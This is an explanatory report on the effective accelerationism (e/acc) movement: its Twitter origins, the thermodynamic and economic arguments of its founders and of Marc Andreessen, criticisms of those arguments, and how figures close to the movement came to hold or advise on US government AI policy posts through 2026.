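# How effective accelerationism spread from founders and investors into US government AI policy

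## What effective accelerationism is and who is involved

Effective accelerationism (e/acc, pronounced "ee-ack") is a movement that began on Twitter, now X, in May 2022. Its supporters believe that technology, above all artificial intelligence (AI), should advance as fast as possible, and that markets rather than regulators should shape its direction. E/acc has no membership list or official programme. People join by adding "e/acc" to a social media profile or by posting under the label. Some of its best-known supporters run or fund technology companies.

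From 2025, investors and technology executives from the same circles held US government posts dealing with AI or advised the people who did. How much e/acc influenced the policies that followed is a separate question, and the answer depends a good deal on who counts as part of the movement.

### Where the name comes from

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) takes part of its name from accelerationism, an older range of theories whose proponents want to speed up capitalism and technological change until they transform society. The best-known proponent is the British philosopher Nick Land, who treats capitalism as a force with a direction of its own. *Trump 2.0 Runs on Tech Accelerationism* (Metcalf, 2025) describes Land as inverting left-wing criticism of capitalism by embracing the systems that the left wanted to resist. Before e/acc appeared, rival camps on Twitter already called themselves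 "left/acc", "right/acc" and "u/acc" (for "unconditional"), according to *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)*, an entry in Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of internet culture.

The other half is a jab at effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. On May 31, 2022, a Twitter user called @zestular, also known as "swarthy", published a newsletter that defined the new term and said it differed from both EA and right-wing accelerationism. Another founder, writing as Beff Jezos, announced e/acc on Twitter that month as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* reports that he later admitted the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost". On July 10, Jezos and a fellow founder, Bayeslord, published a more earnest text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*.

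In a footnote to the notes, the founders credit Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, but they take little else from him by name. Older accelerationists did not see the newcomers as heirs. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), a blog post by one of the self-described "original" accelerationists, concludes that e/acc was "a centrist accelerationism" all along.

The term "accelerationism" causes confusion because it also refers to a strategy of neo-Nazi groups that hope to bring on social collapse through violence. E/acc has no part in that strategy.

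### The quarrel with effective altruism

Effective altruism (EA) dates from 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Part of the movement later turned to AI safety, which aims to prevent harm from advanced AI. Forlini (2026) writes in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that many adherents took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they believe AI could greatly advance humanity but could also destroy it.

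According to The New Atlantis, this was for years a small research field that wealthy technologists supported much as a financier might support the arts. That changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In March 2023 over a thousand people, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause work for at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In May leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement warning of a "risk of extinction from AI".

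E/acc began several months before ChatGPT was released, but these appeals by technologists to limit their own technology gave it something concrete to oppose. Its supporters call people who warn of AI catastrophe "doomers" and people who want slower development "decels", short for decelerationists. The founders had already opposed "anti-AGI factions of EA" in the 2022 notes. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across most mental work. The founders object that free markets adapt to a new technology better than any central authority can.

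The two camps agree on some points despite the insults. Both expect AI to become powerful enough to remake civilisation. Bayeslord has said that e/acc does not oppose work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, and called such "reliability engineering" valuable. He wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose". The camps mainly disagree about who should set the pace of development and whether fear of the worst case is a good reason to slow it.

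### The people and organisations

- Guillaume Verdon, a former Google quantum computing engineer, is the man behind Beff Jezos and a co-founder of Extropic, a start-up that, according to Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024), is developing a new kind of chip for running AI models.
- Bayeslord is the pseudonym of another e/acc founder.
- Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who co-created the early web browser Mosaic, calls his own position "techno-optimism".
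- Ben Horowitz is his business partner and the other founder of their firm.
- Andreessen Horowitz, known as a16z, is that firm, a venture capital investor in AI, cryptocurrency and other technology.
- Garry Tan is the president of Y Combinator and describes himself as a moderate Democrat.
- Y Combinator is a Silicon Valley programme that gives young start-ups money and training in return for shares.
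- David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was President Trump's first "AI czar", the informal title for the White House's lead official or adviser on AI.
- Sriram Krishnan was a partner at a16z from 2021 to November 2024 and then a White House adviser on AI, recruited by Sacks, according to the Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks such moves.
- Michael Kratsios directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.
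- Scott Kupor, a former managing partner at a16z, became head of the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency, in 2025.
- *All-In* is a podcast on technology, business and politics whose regular hosts are Sacks and three other investors: Chamath Palihapitiya, David Friedberg and Jason Calacanis.

### Three steps of closeness

These people stand at very different distances from e/acc. Three steps separate them:

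1. The person used the label: put "e/acc" in a profile, posted it as a slogan, or spoke of the movement as "we".
2. The person praised or promoted the movement without taking the label.
3. The person only favoured similar policies, such as fast AI development with few rules.

Andreessen and Tan used the label, as did Verdon and Bayeslord. Metcalf notes that Andreessen put it in his Twitter bio. Fortune (2023) reported that he also posted "E/acc!" in November 2023, the weekend after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Tan, replying to a critic, called e/acc "nonpartisan" and added, "We care deeply for creating as much human abundance as possible."

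Lists of supporters in the press are less exact. The New Atlantis names five technology figures whose attention e/acc had caught, including Andreessen, Tan and the science investor Jim O'Neill, who became deputy secretary of health in 2025. It says "some of" them put the label in their names or bios but doesn't specify which, so the list is evidence only that O'Neill was interested in e/acc.

Promotion of e/acc without the label is easiest to see in an organisation. a16z gave the movement a platform in August 2025, when it posted *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025) on its website, a podcast conversation that covers the "thermodynamic roots" of e/acc. This doesn't mean that everyone who worked at the firm shared the movement's beliefs, so Krishnan's and Kupor's years there are not enough by themselves to place either man above the third step.

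Sacks is harder to place because he shares the movement's enemies and some of its words, but not its view of the technology. In November 2025 he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which Roytburg (2025) describes as his name for a supposed $1 billion plot by a network of effective altruists. Three months earlier he had called the state of AI "Goldilocks". According to Fortune (2025), he argued that the leading models were clustering at similar levels of performance, so the feared rapid "takeoff", in which one AI improves itself and leaves all rivals behind, had not happened. The founders of e/acc wrote that they wanted to hasten a "technocapital singularity", whereas Sacks presented the lack of a takeoff as reassuring. On this evidence he belongs at the third step. His use of "doomer" is weak evidence of a closer tie because the word is now so common.

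News reports seldom draw these distinctions. In *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, Basu (2026) writes of Trump's "accelerationist AI doctrine" and sums up the agenda Sacks helped build as moving fast, removing regulatory barriers, and treating China as the overriding threat. The first two points would please any e/acc supporter. The third has a different origin, since the founders' notes mention China's ruling party only once, in passing, as an example of total surveillance. The administration also hasn't always trusted markets. By June 2026 Trump was considering government stakes in AI companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (2026).

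Other writers include more people and companies. In an essay on the factions around Trump, Hausenloy (2025) counts Andreessen, a16z, Meta and Nvidia as "accelerationists". This is a fair description of what they lobby for, but Nvidia sells the chips AI runs on and would have reason to oppose limits on AI even if e/acc did not exist. Metcalf goes further, grouping Land, the anti-democratic blogger Curtis Yarvin, Verdon, Andreessen and Musk under one "techno-accelerationism", with Trump as its vehicle. Musk fits badly, because most e/acc supporters would call someone with his views on AI risk a doomer. He signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause, and Hausenloy quotes him putting the chance that AI kills everyone at 10 to 20%.

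Counting all these people as e/acc therefore makes the movement look much larger in government than the evidence supports. Of the four who demonstrably used the label, only Andreessen has a known federal role, a seat on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), an outside advisory body. Sacks, Krishnan, Kratsios and Kupor held the offices with daily influence, but a shared dislike of regulation is not enough to link them to e/acc.

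The steps measure only what people openly said about the movement, so they may miss some of its influence. An official can take an argument from an e/acc post without mentioning the source, while a tag in a profile is easy to add and may mean little.

### Timeline

Several of the government posts changed hands in 2026. Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been AI czar for Trump's first year back in office, became co-chair of PCAST, where Friedberg also has a seat. Basu describes Sacks as still having direct access to the president. Krishnan left the White House in June. NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that Clayton became AI czar in October. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is a former federal prosecutor and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

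| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 31, 2022 | @zestular publishes the newsletter that defines effective accelerationism. |
| July 10, 2022 | Beff Jezos and Bayeslord publish their notes on its principles. |
| October 16, 2023 | Andreessen publishes "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". |
| November 18, 2023 | Andreessen posts "E/acc!" during the leadership crisis at OpenAI. |
| December 2023 | *Forbes* reveals that Beff Jezos is Guillaume Verdon. |
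| December 2024 | Trump, as president-elect, picks Sacks as AI and crypto czar and Krishnan as senior AI adviser. |
| February 2025 | Vice President JD Vance promises a deregulatory AI policy in a speech in Paris. |
| July 23, 2025 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan. |
| December 11, 2025 | Trump signs an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. |
| June 2026 | Trump weakens a plan for 90-day government reviews of the most capable new AI models, after objections from Sacks and industry leaders. |
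| September 2026 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and other officials publicly attack effective altruism. |
| October 4, 2026 | Trump names Clayton AI czar, at the head of a new "Super Intelligence Force". |
| November 2026 | The US holds midterm elections, for which Sacks had endorsed a campaign operation of over $100 million meant to promote Trump's AI agenda. |

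## What the founding texts argue

Four short texts contain most of the case for e/acc. The movement's founders wrote two of them, the May 2022 newsletter that defined the term and the notes that followed in July. Marc Andreessen wrote the other two in 2023, "Why AI Will Save the World" in June and "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October. All four favour rapid technological progress with few rules, but the founders start from physics and Andreessen starts from economics. This difference matters for any claim about influence, because a politician could accept everything Andreessen writes about growth without having heard of the founders' thermodynamics.

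### The argument from physics

The newsletter outlines its ideas more than it argues for them. According to the culture site Studio Dirt, the newsletter describes the universe as an optimisation process that creates constantly expanding life, and predicts that markets and technology will evolve beyond human comprehension. Mother Jones quotes a passage that looks forward to "the next evolution of consciousness".

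In July Beff Jezos and Bayeslord tried to give this a scientific basis. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* is a long series of bullet points, and the main line of reasoning goes like this:

1. Matter that receives energy from outside tends to rearrange itself so that it absorbs more of that energy and turns it into waste heat. The physicist Jeremy England calls this "dissipative adaptation".
2. Life is matter that does this well. Living things capture free energy, meaning energy that can do useful work, and they reproduce because more copies capture more of it.
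3. Intelligence helps organisms to spot patterns that lead to resources, so it continues the same process on a shorter timescale.
4. States and companies are "meta-organisms" made up of many people. Under capitalism they compete, and resources flow to those that are useful to civilisation as a whole. Capitalism is therefore a form of intelligence too.
5. Machines can carry intelligence beyond biology and out into space, where most of the free energy lies.
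6. People should follow the "will of the universe" and speed the process up.

Guillaume Verdon, the engineer behind Beff Jezos, measures progress by the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by whether they can use all the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy. He and Bayeslord declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence, so a future in which conscious machines replace human beings could count as a success. They dismiss the worry that the machines might have no inner experience, arguing that evolution would favour conscious intelligences over "zombie" ones, but they give no evidence for this.

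The founders write nearly as much about regulators as about physics. They argue that regulators work from models simple enough for humans to understand, while an economy is chaotic and information gets worse as it travels up a hierarchy. In their view, even a state that could observe everything would fail, because it would still have to compress what it saw into human language. They also cite Fisher's fundamental theorem, a result from genetics in which the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variation in fitness within it. They conclude that rules that make companies and technologies more alike would slow adaptation.

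The theorem describes populations in which the failures die out and the rest carry on. A market works like this when a start-up goes bankrupt. But an experiment that harmed everybody would leave no unaffected population to learn from it, and people who warn of AI catastrophe mean this kind of failure. The argument about regulators' limited knowledge is stronger and does not need thermodynamics. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar case against central planning decades earlier.

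### How far England's theory goes

England's theory is real physics, but it covers much less than the founders need. It starts from a relation that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999. Suppose that a system moves from one state to another and gives off heat to its surroundings. Crooks compared the chance of this process with the chance of seeing it run backwards:

chance of reverse process ÷ chance of forward process = e^(−ΔS)

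Here ΔS is the entropy that the forward process adds to the surroundings, in units that set Boltzmann's constant to one. Entropy measures, loosely, how far energy has spread out into a form that can no longer do work. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a post on the forum LessWrong that works through one of England's papers, illustrates the relation with a billiard table. If the table had no friction, ΔS would be zero and the balls could retrace their paths. On a real table, the cloth warms as the balls slow down, and there is practically no chance that this heat will concentrate again and push the balls back.

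England extended the relation from exact arrangements of atoms to states that somebody can measure, such as a dish containing 1,000 bacteria. He then compared two possible end states of a system that an outside force is driving. Four things decide which is more likely:

- how close each state is to thermal equilibrium with the surroundings (closer is likelier)
- how easily the system could revert to where it started (easier is likelier, because a path that is hard to retrace also tends to be hard to take)
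- how much work the system absorbs and dissipates on the way (more is likelier)
- how consistent this dissipation is across the possible paths (more consistent is likelier)

Only the term for dissipated work matches the founders' slogan, and it favours dissipation only if everything else is equal, which is rarely true of living things. An organism is far from equilibrium and takes many steps to build, so the terms for equilibrium and reversal can easily outweigh the rest. The founders leave this out when they write that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy. They credit the claim to a "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem", a name that combines three separate results.

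The LessWrong post disputes e/acc's interpretation of England's derivation, but not the derivation itself. In one of its examples, sunlight that falls on a tree ends up as heat, but so does sunlight that falls on bare soil, so dissipation gives little reason to expect the tree. (The two cases differ somewhat, because plants change how much light the ground absorbs.) Mercury is smaller than Earth but closer to the Sun, so it receives and dissipates roughly as much solar energy in total, yet it has no life. Explaining the difference requires studying each planet's chemistry, which England's equation was supposed to make unnecessary.

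The claim about the "will of the universe" is even weaker. The theory applies to systems that receive usable energy from outside, as Earth does from the Sun, and the universe has no known outside source. Life would also be a poor way to produce entropy, if that were the aim. The post compares feeding a mass of nutrients to bacteria with dropping the same mass into a black hole formed from a star. The black hole produces more entropy, however long the bacteria multiply.

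England does not extend the theory from organisms to economics, as the philosopher Émile Torres points out in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*. The equation could in principle apply to an economy, which is a physical system with an outside source of energy, but in practice nobody could calculate the probabilities it requires. The founders also change terms between the start of the notes, where life converts free energy into entropy, and the end, where civilisation converts it into "utility". Entropy and utility are very different, since burning oil in open pits would produce plenty of entropy but nothing that anybody wanted.

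### Whether anyone ought to help

Even if the physics were right and the universe did tend towards larger and smarter civilisations, the founders would still need to explain why people should help. A statement about what happens does not by itself give anyone a reason to act, which philosophers call the is-ought problem. In the LessWrong post's example, nature also tends to kill a large share of infants, and people have never felt bound to go along with that.

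The founders could close the gap by saying outright that they value more intelligence in the universe. This would be an ordinary moral view. According to Truthdig, effective altruists who focus on the far future also hope to spread conscious life beyond Earth, and many of them would accept that it need not be biological. But then the founders could no longer rely on thermodynamics to settle anything, and would have to defend their values against people who care more about the humans alive now.

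One e/acc reply is that resistance is futile. According to Studio Dirt, the newsletter treats it as certain that markets and technology will outgrow human understanding. In the July notes, the founders add that higher forms of intelligence "will be naturally statistically favored". This does not answer the objection, because if something is truly inevitable, people have no duty to prevent it or to speed it up. The universe will probably run out of usable energy one day, but nobody takes this as a reason to waste some now. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* similarly complains that e/acc subordinates human dignity to a technological imperative by presenting that imperative as inevitable.

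It is also doubtful that the founders think progress is inevitable, since they warn that over-regulation slows it. Andreessen writes that President Nixon called in 1973 for 1,000 nuclear power plants by the year 2000, and that the country never built them because of hostile ideas. His account implies that a society can hold back a major technology for half a century.

A narrower version of the reply is harder to dismiss. The founders argue that an adaptive system will eventually outperform a static one, so a company or country that stops may lose to others that carry on. This argument depends on whether rivals could agree to slow down together and check that everyone complied, not on thermodynamics. It is also the easiest version to use in Washington, with China as the rival.

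### Andreessen's argument from growth and markets

Marc Andreessen told an interviewer that he wrote his June 2023 essay, "Why AI Will Save the World", because a "hysterical freakout" over AI had reached Washington (Shin, 2023). In the essay, he describes AI as a technology that people own and control like any other, and he dismisses killer robots as something from the movies (Andreessen, 2023). Among other benefits, he promises an endlessly patient AI tutor for every child and an AI collaborator for every scientist.

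a16z's *Why AI Will Save the World* divides the people who want AI regulation into "Baptists" and "bootleggers". The terms come from an old economics joke about alcohol bans, which Baptists supported out of conviction and bootleggers because a ban was good for business. In the essay's account, AI's Baptists sincerely fear catastrophe, while its bootleggers are companies that want rules to keep competitors out. The essay challenges the Baptists with the question "What is the testable hypothesis?", asking what would prove their fear wrong and how anyone would recognise that danger was near.

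These are fair questions to ask anyone who predicts disaster, but his own prediction does not meet the same standard. He does not say what result would show that AI will not save the world. Governments also often have to act on risks before a decisive test is possible, and the decisive test of a risk to everyone would be the disaster itself.

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) turns this defence of AI into a general theory of progress. He believes everything good comes from economic growth, which has three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Birth rates are falling and resources are limited, he argues, so only technology can keep growth going forever. He thinks free markets are the best way to develop technology because prices bring together knowledge that no central planner could collect. He calls intelligence "the ultimate engine of progress"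 and concludes that because AI multiplies it, people should develop AI as fast as they can.

Andreessen's case is more conventional than the founders', and much evidence supports parts of it. Economists widely agree that technology drives long-run growth and that growth has lifted enormous numbers of people out of poverty. But Andreessen goes too far when he uses economic findings to argue that little can go wrong.

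He cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create, and concludes that innovation is "inherently philanthropic". But the figure describes only how an innovation's benefits are split between its creators and everyone else. It does not measure harm to third parties or show how the other 98% is distributed within society. Mother Jones adds that people already have the tools to deal with problems such as homelessness and deaths in childbirth, which suggests that a lack of invention is not always the problem.

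Andreessen also argues that comparative advantage "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology". Comparative advantage is the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, but it does not guarantee that the weaker party earns enough to live on. Whether AI will leave people with well-paid work is an open question. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that many economists expect new jobs to replace the old ones, as in earlier industrial revolutions, while many AI researchers think machines able to do most mental work could cause mass unemployment.

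### His enemies, and what he took from e/acc

A long section of the manifesto describes enemies, which Andreessen says are bad ideas rather than bad people. He says society has suffered a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology for six decades, under names including "existential risk", "sustainability", "ESG" (environmental, social and governance standards for companies), "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". He also attacks central planning, bureaucracy, monopolies, universities and the precautionary principle, the idea that people should hold back a new technology until they have good evidence that it is safe.

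These ideas have little in common except that each can give someone a reason to restrain a technology company. A philosopher who studies human extinction and a manager who writes a bank's sustainability report would probably not see each other as allies. But the list is useful for building a political coalition, because a conservative who resented ESG or content moderation could now see AI safety as more of the same without having studied AI. Fortune (2023) accordingly described the manifesto as a political and economic tract, "a defense of infinite growth and libertarian capitalism".

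In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) coded 14 texts by seven technology leaders, sentence by sentence, and scored how strongly each text presented technology as the superior answer to social problems and how much space it gave to the opposite view. Both of Andreessen's essays were extreme cases of one-sided enthusiasm. Pérez-Urbina found no acknowledged concern in the manifesto, and more dismissive language than in any other text in the sample. In the 13 other texts, the technology leaders acknowledged some risk, but always justified it or offered a way to manage it.

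The scores depend on weights that Pérez-Urbina chose, and "no concern at all" is slightly too strong. Andreessen concedes that machines take some choices away from people, but says material abundance more than makes up for it. This concern is about technology in general, which may be why it did not count as a concern about AI.

In the same analysis, five of the seven executives took a more strongly pro-technology line in the later of their two texts. Pérez-Urbina suggests several reasons for the shift: technical breakthroughs, commercial competition, rivalry with China and a reaction against the safety debate of early 2023. Any of these could have led an executive to take that line without ever having read an e/acc post.

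Andreessen had certainly read some of the founders' writing. His list of "patron saints" includes the Twitter accounts of Beff Jezos and Bayeslord, alongside Adam Smith, Nick Land and John Galt, a hero of an Ayn Rand novel. He says he believes in "accelerationism", which he defines as deliberately propelling technological development. Like the founders, he treats markets as an evolving form of intelligence, praises variance and wants people to use vastly more energy. He takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" directly from Land.

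Andreessen's manifesto leaves out the physics and does not mention entropy, Jeremy England or the will of the universe. The founders say they have no special loyalty to biology, but Andreessen insists that the techno-capital machine "works for us" and that people will always be the masters of technology. He wants a population of 50 billion or more. He also brings in national power, arguing that liberal democracies with weak technology lose to autocratic rivals.

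Later writers often combine the two, so the differences are easy to miss. O'Neill and colleagues list four of the main arguments of effective accelerationism: that everything good comes from growth, that free markets organise technology best, that human wants are infinite, and that people should drive intelligence and energy towards infinity together. All four are in Andreessen's manifesto. Many readers now treat the manifesto as the movement's doctrine, and it is far easier to present to a legislator than a version in which machines may replace mankind.

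### Does slowing AI cost lives?

The manifesto's most serious moral claim is that any deceleration of AI "will cost lives", because AI could help to prevent deaths from causes such as disease and car crashes. Andreessen calls deaths that an AI would have prevented had it been built "a form of murder". Verdon has similarly called deceleration "the real killer".

A simple calculation can test the claim, using illustrative figures rather than forecasts. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent 1% of these deaths, a pause that delayed every benefit by one year would lead to about 600,000 additional deaths.

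Those 600,000 lives are 0.0075% of the 8 billion people alive. A year's delay would therefore break even if it lowered the chance that AI kills everyone by 0.0075 percentage points, or roughly 1 in 13,000. Any larger reduction would save more lives, on average, than the delay lost. If AI prevented 10% of deaths instead, the break-even point would rise to 0.075 percentage points. Even if AI prevented every death, it would rise to only 0.75 percentage points.

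Andreessen is right that delay can kill people, and advocates of a pause ought to say so. But that loss is small compared with even a slight change in the risk of extinction. The dispute is about how big that risk is and how much a delay would reduce it. Verdon puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at "zero or near zero", according to Truthdig. If the whole risk is below 0.0075%, no delay in the first example could save as many lives as it lost. Many specialists disagree with Verdon's estimate. In a 2023 survey that O'Neill and colleagues cite, 38% of computer scientists gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes such as human extinction. If the risk is 10%, a pause would save as many lives as it lost even if it removed less than a thousandth of the danger.

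These estimates are opinions, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to base them on. Even a high estimate does not mean that a pause would work. Researchers would have to use the extra year to make AI safer, and a pause that let a less careful rival take the lead could increase the danger.

The answer also depends on whose lives are counted. The calculation above includes only people alive today. Effective altruists who also count future generations consider extinction much worse, so they would accept a delay for an even smaller reduction in risk. Verdon wants to protect "life itself, as a whole", so he might not regard the end of humanity as a total loss if conscious machines survived. Andreessen can't take that view because he says that technology exists to serve people. His argument therefore depends almost entirely on the belief that the risk is negligible, and he gives no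 estimate of it in the manifesto.

### The critics and Buterin's alternative

Some critics think the philosophy matters less than the money. In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, the technology writer Molly White describes both e/acc and effective altruism as "a thin philosophical veneer" over Silicon Valley's usual impulses. TIME reported that Andreessen's firm, a16z, had backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023. These investments don't make his arguments wrong, but they gave him good reason to oppose AI regulation whether or not he had ever come across e/acc, which makes it harder to credit the movement with changing his mind.

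Others think the two sides are more alike than they admit. Opinio Juris' *Conjuring the End* (2025) treats e/acc and effective altruism as rival stories of "doom and glory", both centred on the arrival of a superior artificial being. Torres calls the quarrel a family dispute. These comparisons fit the founders well, since they share the effective altruists' interest in the cosmic future, but they fit Andreessen less well, since he mostly writes about prices, jobs and energy.

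The economic criticism is more useful for judging policy. O'Neill and colleagues worry more about accelerationists' faith that markets will guide technology well than about their faith in technology itself. They come from post-growth economics, whose supporters reject rising GDP as a goal for rich countries, so Andreessen would dispute their starting point. But someone who wants growth can still doubt that the pursuit of profit alone will lead to safe AI.

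Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied to the manifesto in November 2023 with an essay called "My techno-optimism". He agrees that technology has done immense good and that delaying it does harm, but he objects to treating all technology as something to speed up or slow down together. He argues that some inventions make it easier to attack people, others make it easier to protect them, and markets will not reliably favour the protective ones. He therefore wants society to speed up defensive technologies, such as vaccines and clean indoor air against pandemics, secure software against hackers, and tools that help people judge what they read.

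Buterin called this approach d/acc, where the "d" can stand for "defensive", "decentralised", "democratic" or "differential". In January 2025 he added stronger measures for AI itself, including making companies and users legally liable for harm. If that was not enough, he suggested that governments should have a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two in an emergency. No e/acc founder would accept this, even though Buterin presents himself as a technological optimist.

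D/acc avoids the worst choice in the lives-lost calculation, because a country could speed up AI for medical research while taking more time over systems that might escape human control. It works less well for general-purpose AI. A model that finds software flaws helps engineers repair them and criminals exploit them, so it is hard to label as defensive. Still, Buterin showed that people can support technology without opposing all restraint.

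### The policies in the four texts

Only Andreessen's June 2023 essay ends with anything like a programme for government. He also calls there for the United States and its allies to win an AI race against China. The official documents of 2025 combined fast development, light regulation and competition with China. On China, they are much closer to his essays than to anything the founders wrote.

| Text | Policy |
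|---|---|
| E/acc newsletter, May 2022 | No specific policy, only a general call to build systems of stewardship that help consciousness survive, whether human or not. |
| *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, July 2022 | Let free markets find uses for new technology, and avoid rules that suppress variety. |
| "Why AI Will Save the World", June 2023 | Let large companies, start-ups and open-source developers build AI freely; stop big companies from using regulation to shut out rivals; use AI for public defence; keep ahead of China. |
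| "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", October 2023 | Abandon the precautionary principle; build nuclear fission and fusion plants; reject a universal basic income; keep America and its allies technologically strong. |

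## How the label spread on X

The founders' notes are long and difficult, but the label "e/acc" is only five characters. People spread it through posts, profile names and Twitter's live audio rooms, called Spaces.

### Late-night audio rooms in 2022

Guillaume Verdon opened his pseudonymous account near the end of his time at Alphabet, Google's parent company. In a December 2023 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*), he explained that guarding his public speech had begun to limit what he let himself think. He met Bayeslord and a few others in X Spaces, where they bonded over making fun of effective altruists. Bayeslord later recalled audiences of 5 to 20 people at three or four in the morning.

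The name came from an exchange on May 31, 2022, reproduced by Know Your Meme, in which one of the group, @creatine_cycle, announced "a new philosophy with the boys" and @zestular replied with "e/acc". Many people who saw the first posts were puzzled or hostile. According to The New Atlantis, several users asked what e/acc was, the political scientist Samo Burja complained that accelerationism was "now just a buzzword", and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru called the group "absolutely bonkers".

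Bayeslord thinks the name caught on anyway because many people in technology already held these beliefs and had no word for them, and because the founders explained very little. He said they were too busy to write 50,000-word replies to their critics, so they posted some principles and hinted at them elsewhere, which left opponents with little to attack. He added that this was unintentional and that the speed of the spread surprised them.

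Some of the early attention came from people who made fun of the movement but still spread its name. In October 2022 a user reported that an e/acc supporter at a meetup had explained the aim as "letting the robots win". The post received 214 likes, slightly more than a joke design for an e/acc flag had received in June.

### Andreessen in a Space, March 2023

Marc Andreessen joined both founders in a Twitter Space in March 2023. diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* ("pmarca" is Andreessen's username) is a rough transcript. It links to a post by Bayeslord, who may have hosted the conversation, but doesn't show who invited whom. Most of the questions came from a speaker labelled Amjad, evidently Amjad Masad, the chief executive of the coding company Replit.

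When Amjad asked Andreessen how he had come to accelerationism, Andreessen said he was not sure he counted as "a full effective accelerationist". He argued that growth and technical progress had been too slow since the 1970s, and that when an economy stagnates, politics turns into a fight over who gets what. He then asked, "Is that e/acc?", and Beff Jezos replied, "Nailed it."

The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose wrote in *The Automation Race* in December 2023 that Andreessen had joined e/acc's Spaces and proclaimed himself a believer. Andreessen was more tentative in the March conversation, and he had worked out his economic argument before anyone told him it counted as e/acc. This suggests that the founders gave him a name for his position more than they changed his mind. They may also have influenced his vocabulary, since Beff Jezos talked repeatedly about the "techno-capital machine"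 seven months before Andreessen used the phrase in his manifesto. But Andreessen also summarised Nick Land's theories during the conversation, so he may not have learned the phrase from the founders.

The speakers were in what Andreessen called "violent agreement". They all disliked the precautionary principle and feared that a small group would control AI. Andreessen compared AI safety advocates to a priesthood and to communist intellectuals who imagine themselves in charge. The speakers also welcomed the recent online leak of the weights of Meta's language model Llama, the learned numbers needed to run it on suitable hardware. Beff Jezos argued that millions of people experimenting with models would always beat 200 researchers in San Francisco.

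Bayeslord also mentioned proposals to license model training, and said that chips were the most fragile point in the supply chain and therefore the easiest place for regulators to take control. This was more specific than anything in the founders' notes from the previous July.

Much of the conversation was about how ideas spread. Beff Jezos said he had designed e/acc as a "memetic warfare weapon of positivity" because gloom about AI was making talented friends depressed. Amjad thought e/acc was still "kind of a nerdy thing". He said stories about killer machines were thousands of years old, and accelerationists had no meme as powerful. Bayeslord agreed that this was a serious gap but expected ChatGPT to do much to close it, since people who found the chatbot useful would stop imagining a robot with red eyes.

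Andreessen was interested in how fringe ideas reach governments. He cited Lenin, who spent years in exile writing articles that hardly anyone read. When Russia fell into crisis, Lenin had a complete programme ready, and the German government gave him money and a train home. Andreessen warned readers to "beware of scribblers" and of governments that support them. He meant people who write about AI safety, and he thought the European Union was already receptive to them. The same pattern could also describe a few pseudonymous writers who gain rich admirers and, through them, the attention of officials in Washington.

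### Why people put it in their profiles

Roose first heard of e/acc in late 2022 and dismissed it as a novelty for "Twitter-addicted techies". Over the following year, Andreessen and Garry Tan added the label to their profiles. The New Atlantis also lists Chris Prucha of Notion and Ciaran Lee of Intercom, both software companies, among the founders who took notice. Most people with the label were much less prominent. *E/acc rising*, a December 2023 essay by Santiago Cortés, describes them as regular users who perhaps hoped to group themselves with people like Andreessen and Tan.

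The e/acc suffix is easy to copy because adding it to a display name takes a few seconds and needs nobody's approval. It then appears beside everything the person posts, so a user with 500 followers who writes about football still advertises e/acc to them. The suffix also lets people who share an opinion find each other. An engineer who privately thinks warnings about AI are overblown can see that colleagues and potential start-up investors agree.

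One user described labels like e/acc as "pronouns for tech people". Ruby Justice Thelot, who teaches design and media theory, compares the label to naming a university in a profile, because people like to associate themselves with something larger that reflects well on them. In an interview that Santiago Cortés quotes, Thelot says e/acc offers technologists an "identity wrapper" in which they are doing something good and have a common enemy.

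People who disagreed with the founders could adapt the suffix, and by late 2023 there were at least seven variants. The musician Grimes suggested "a/acc", for aligned acceleration, in March 2023, and Vitalik Buterin's d/acc followed in November. Each variant criticised the original to some degree but kept the "acc" suffix, which reminded readers of the original movement. Verdon welcomed the variants, telling Fridman that many of them would be "very hard to pinpoint and stop".

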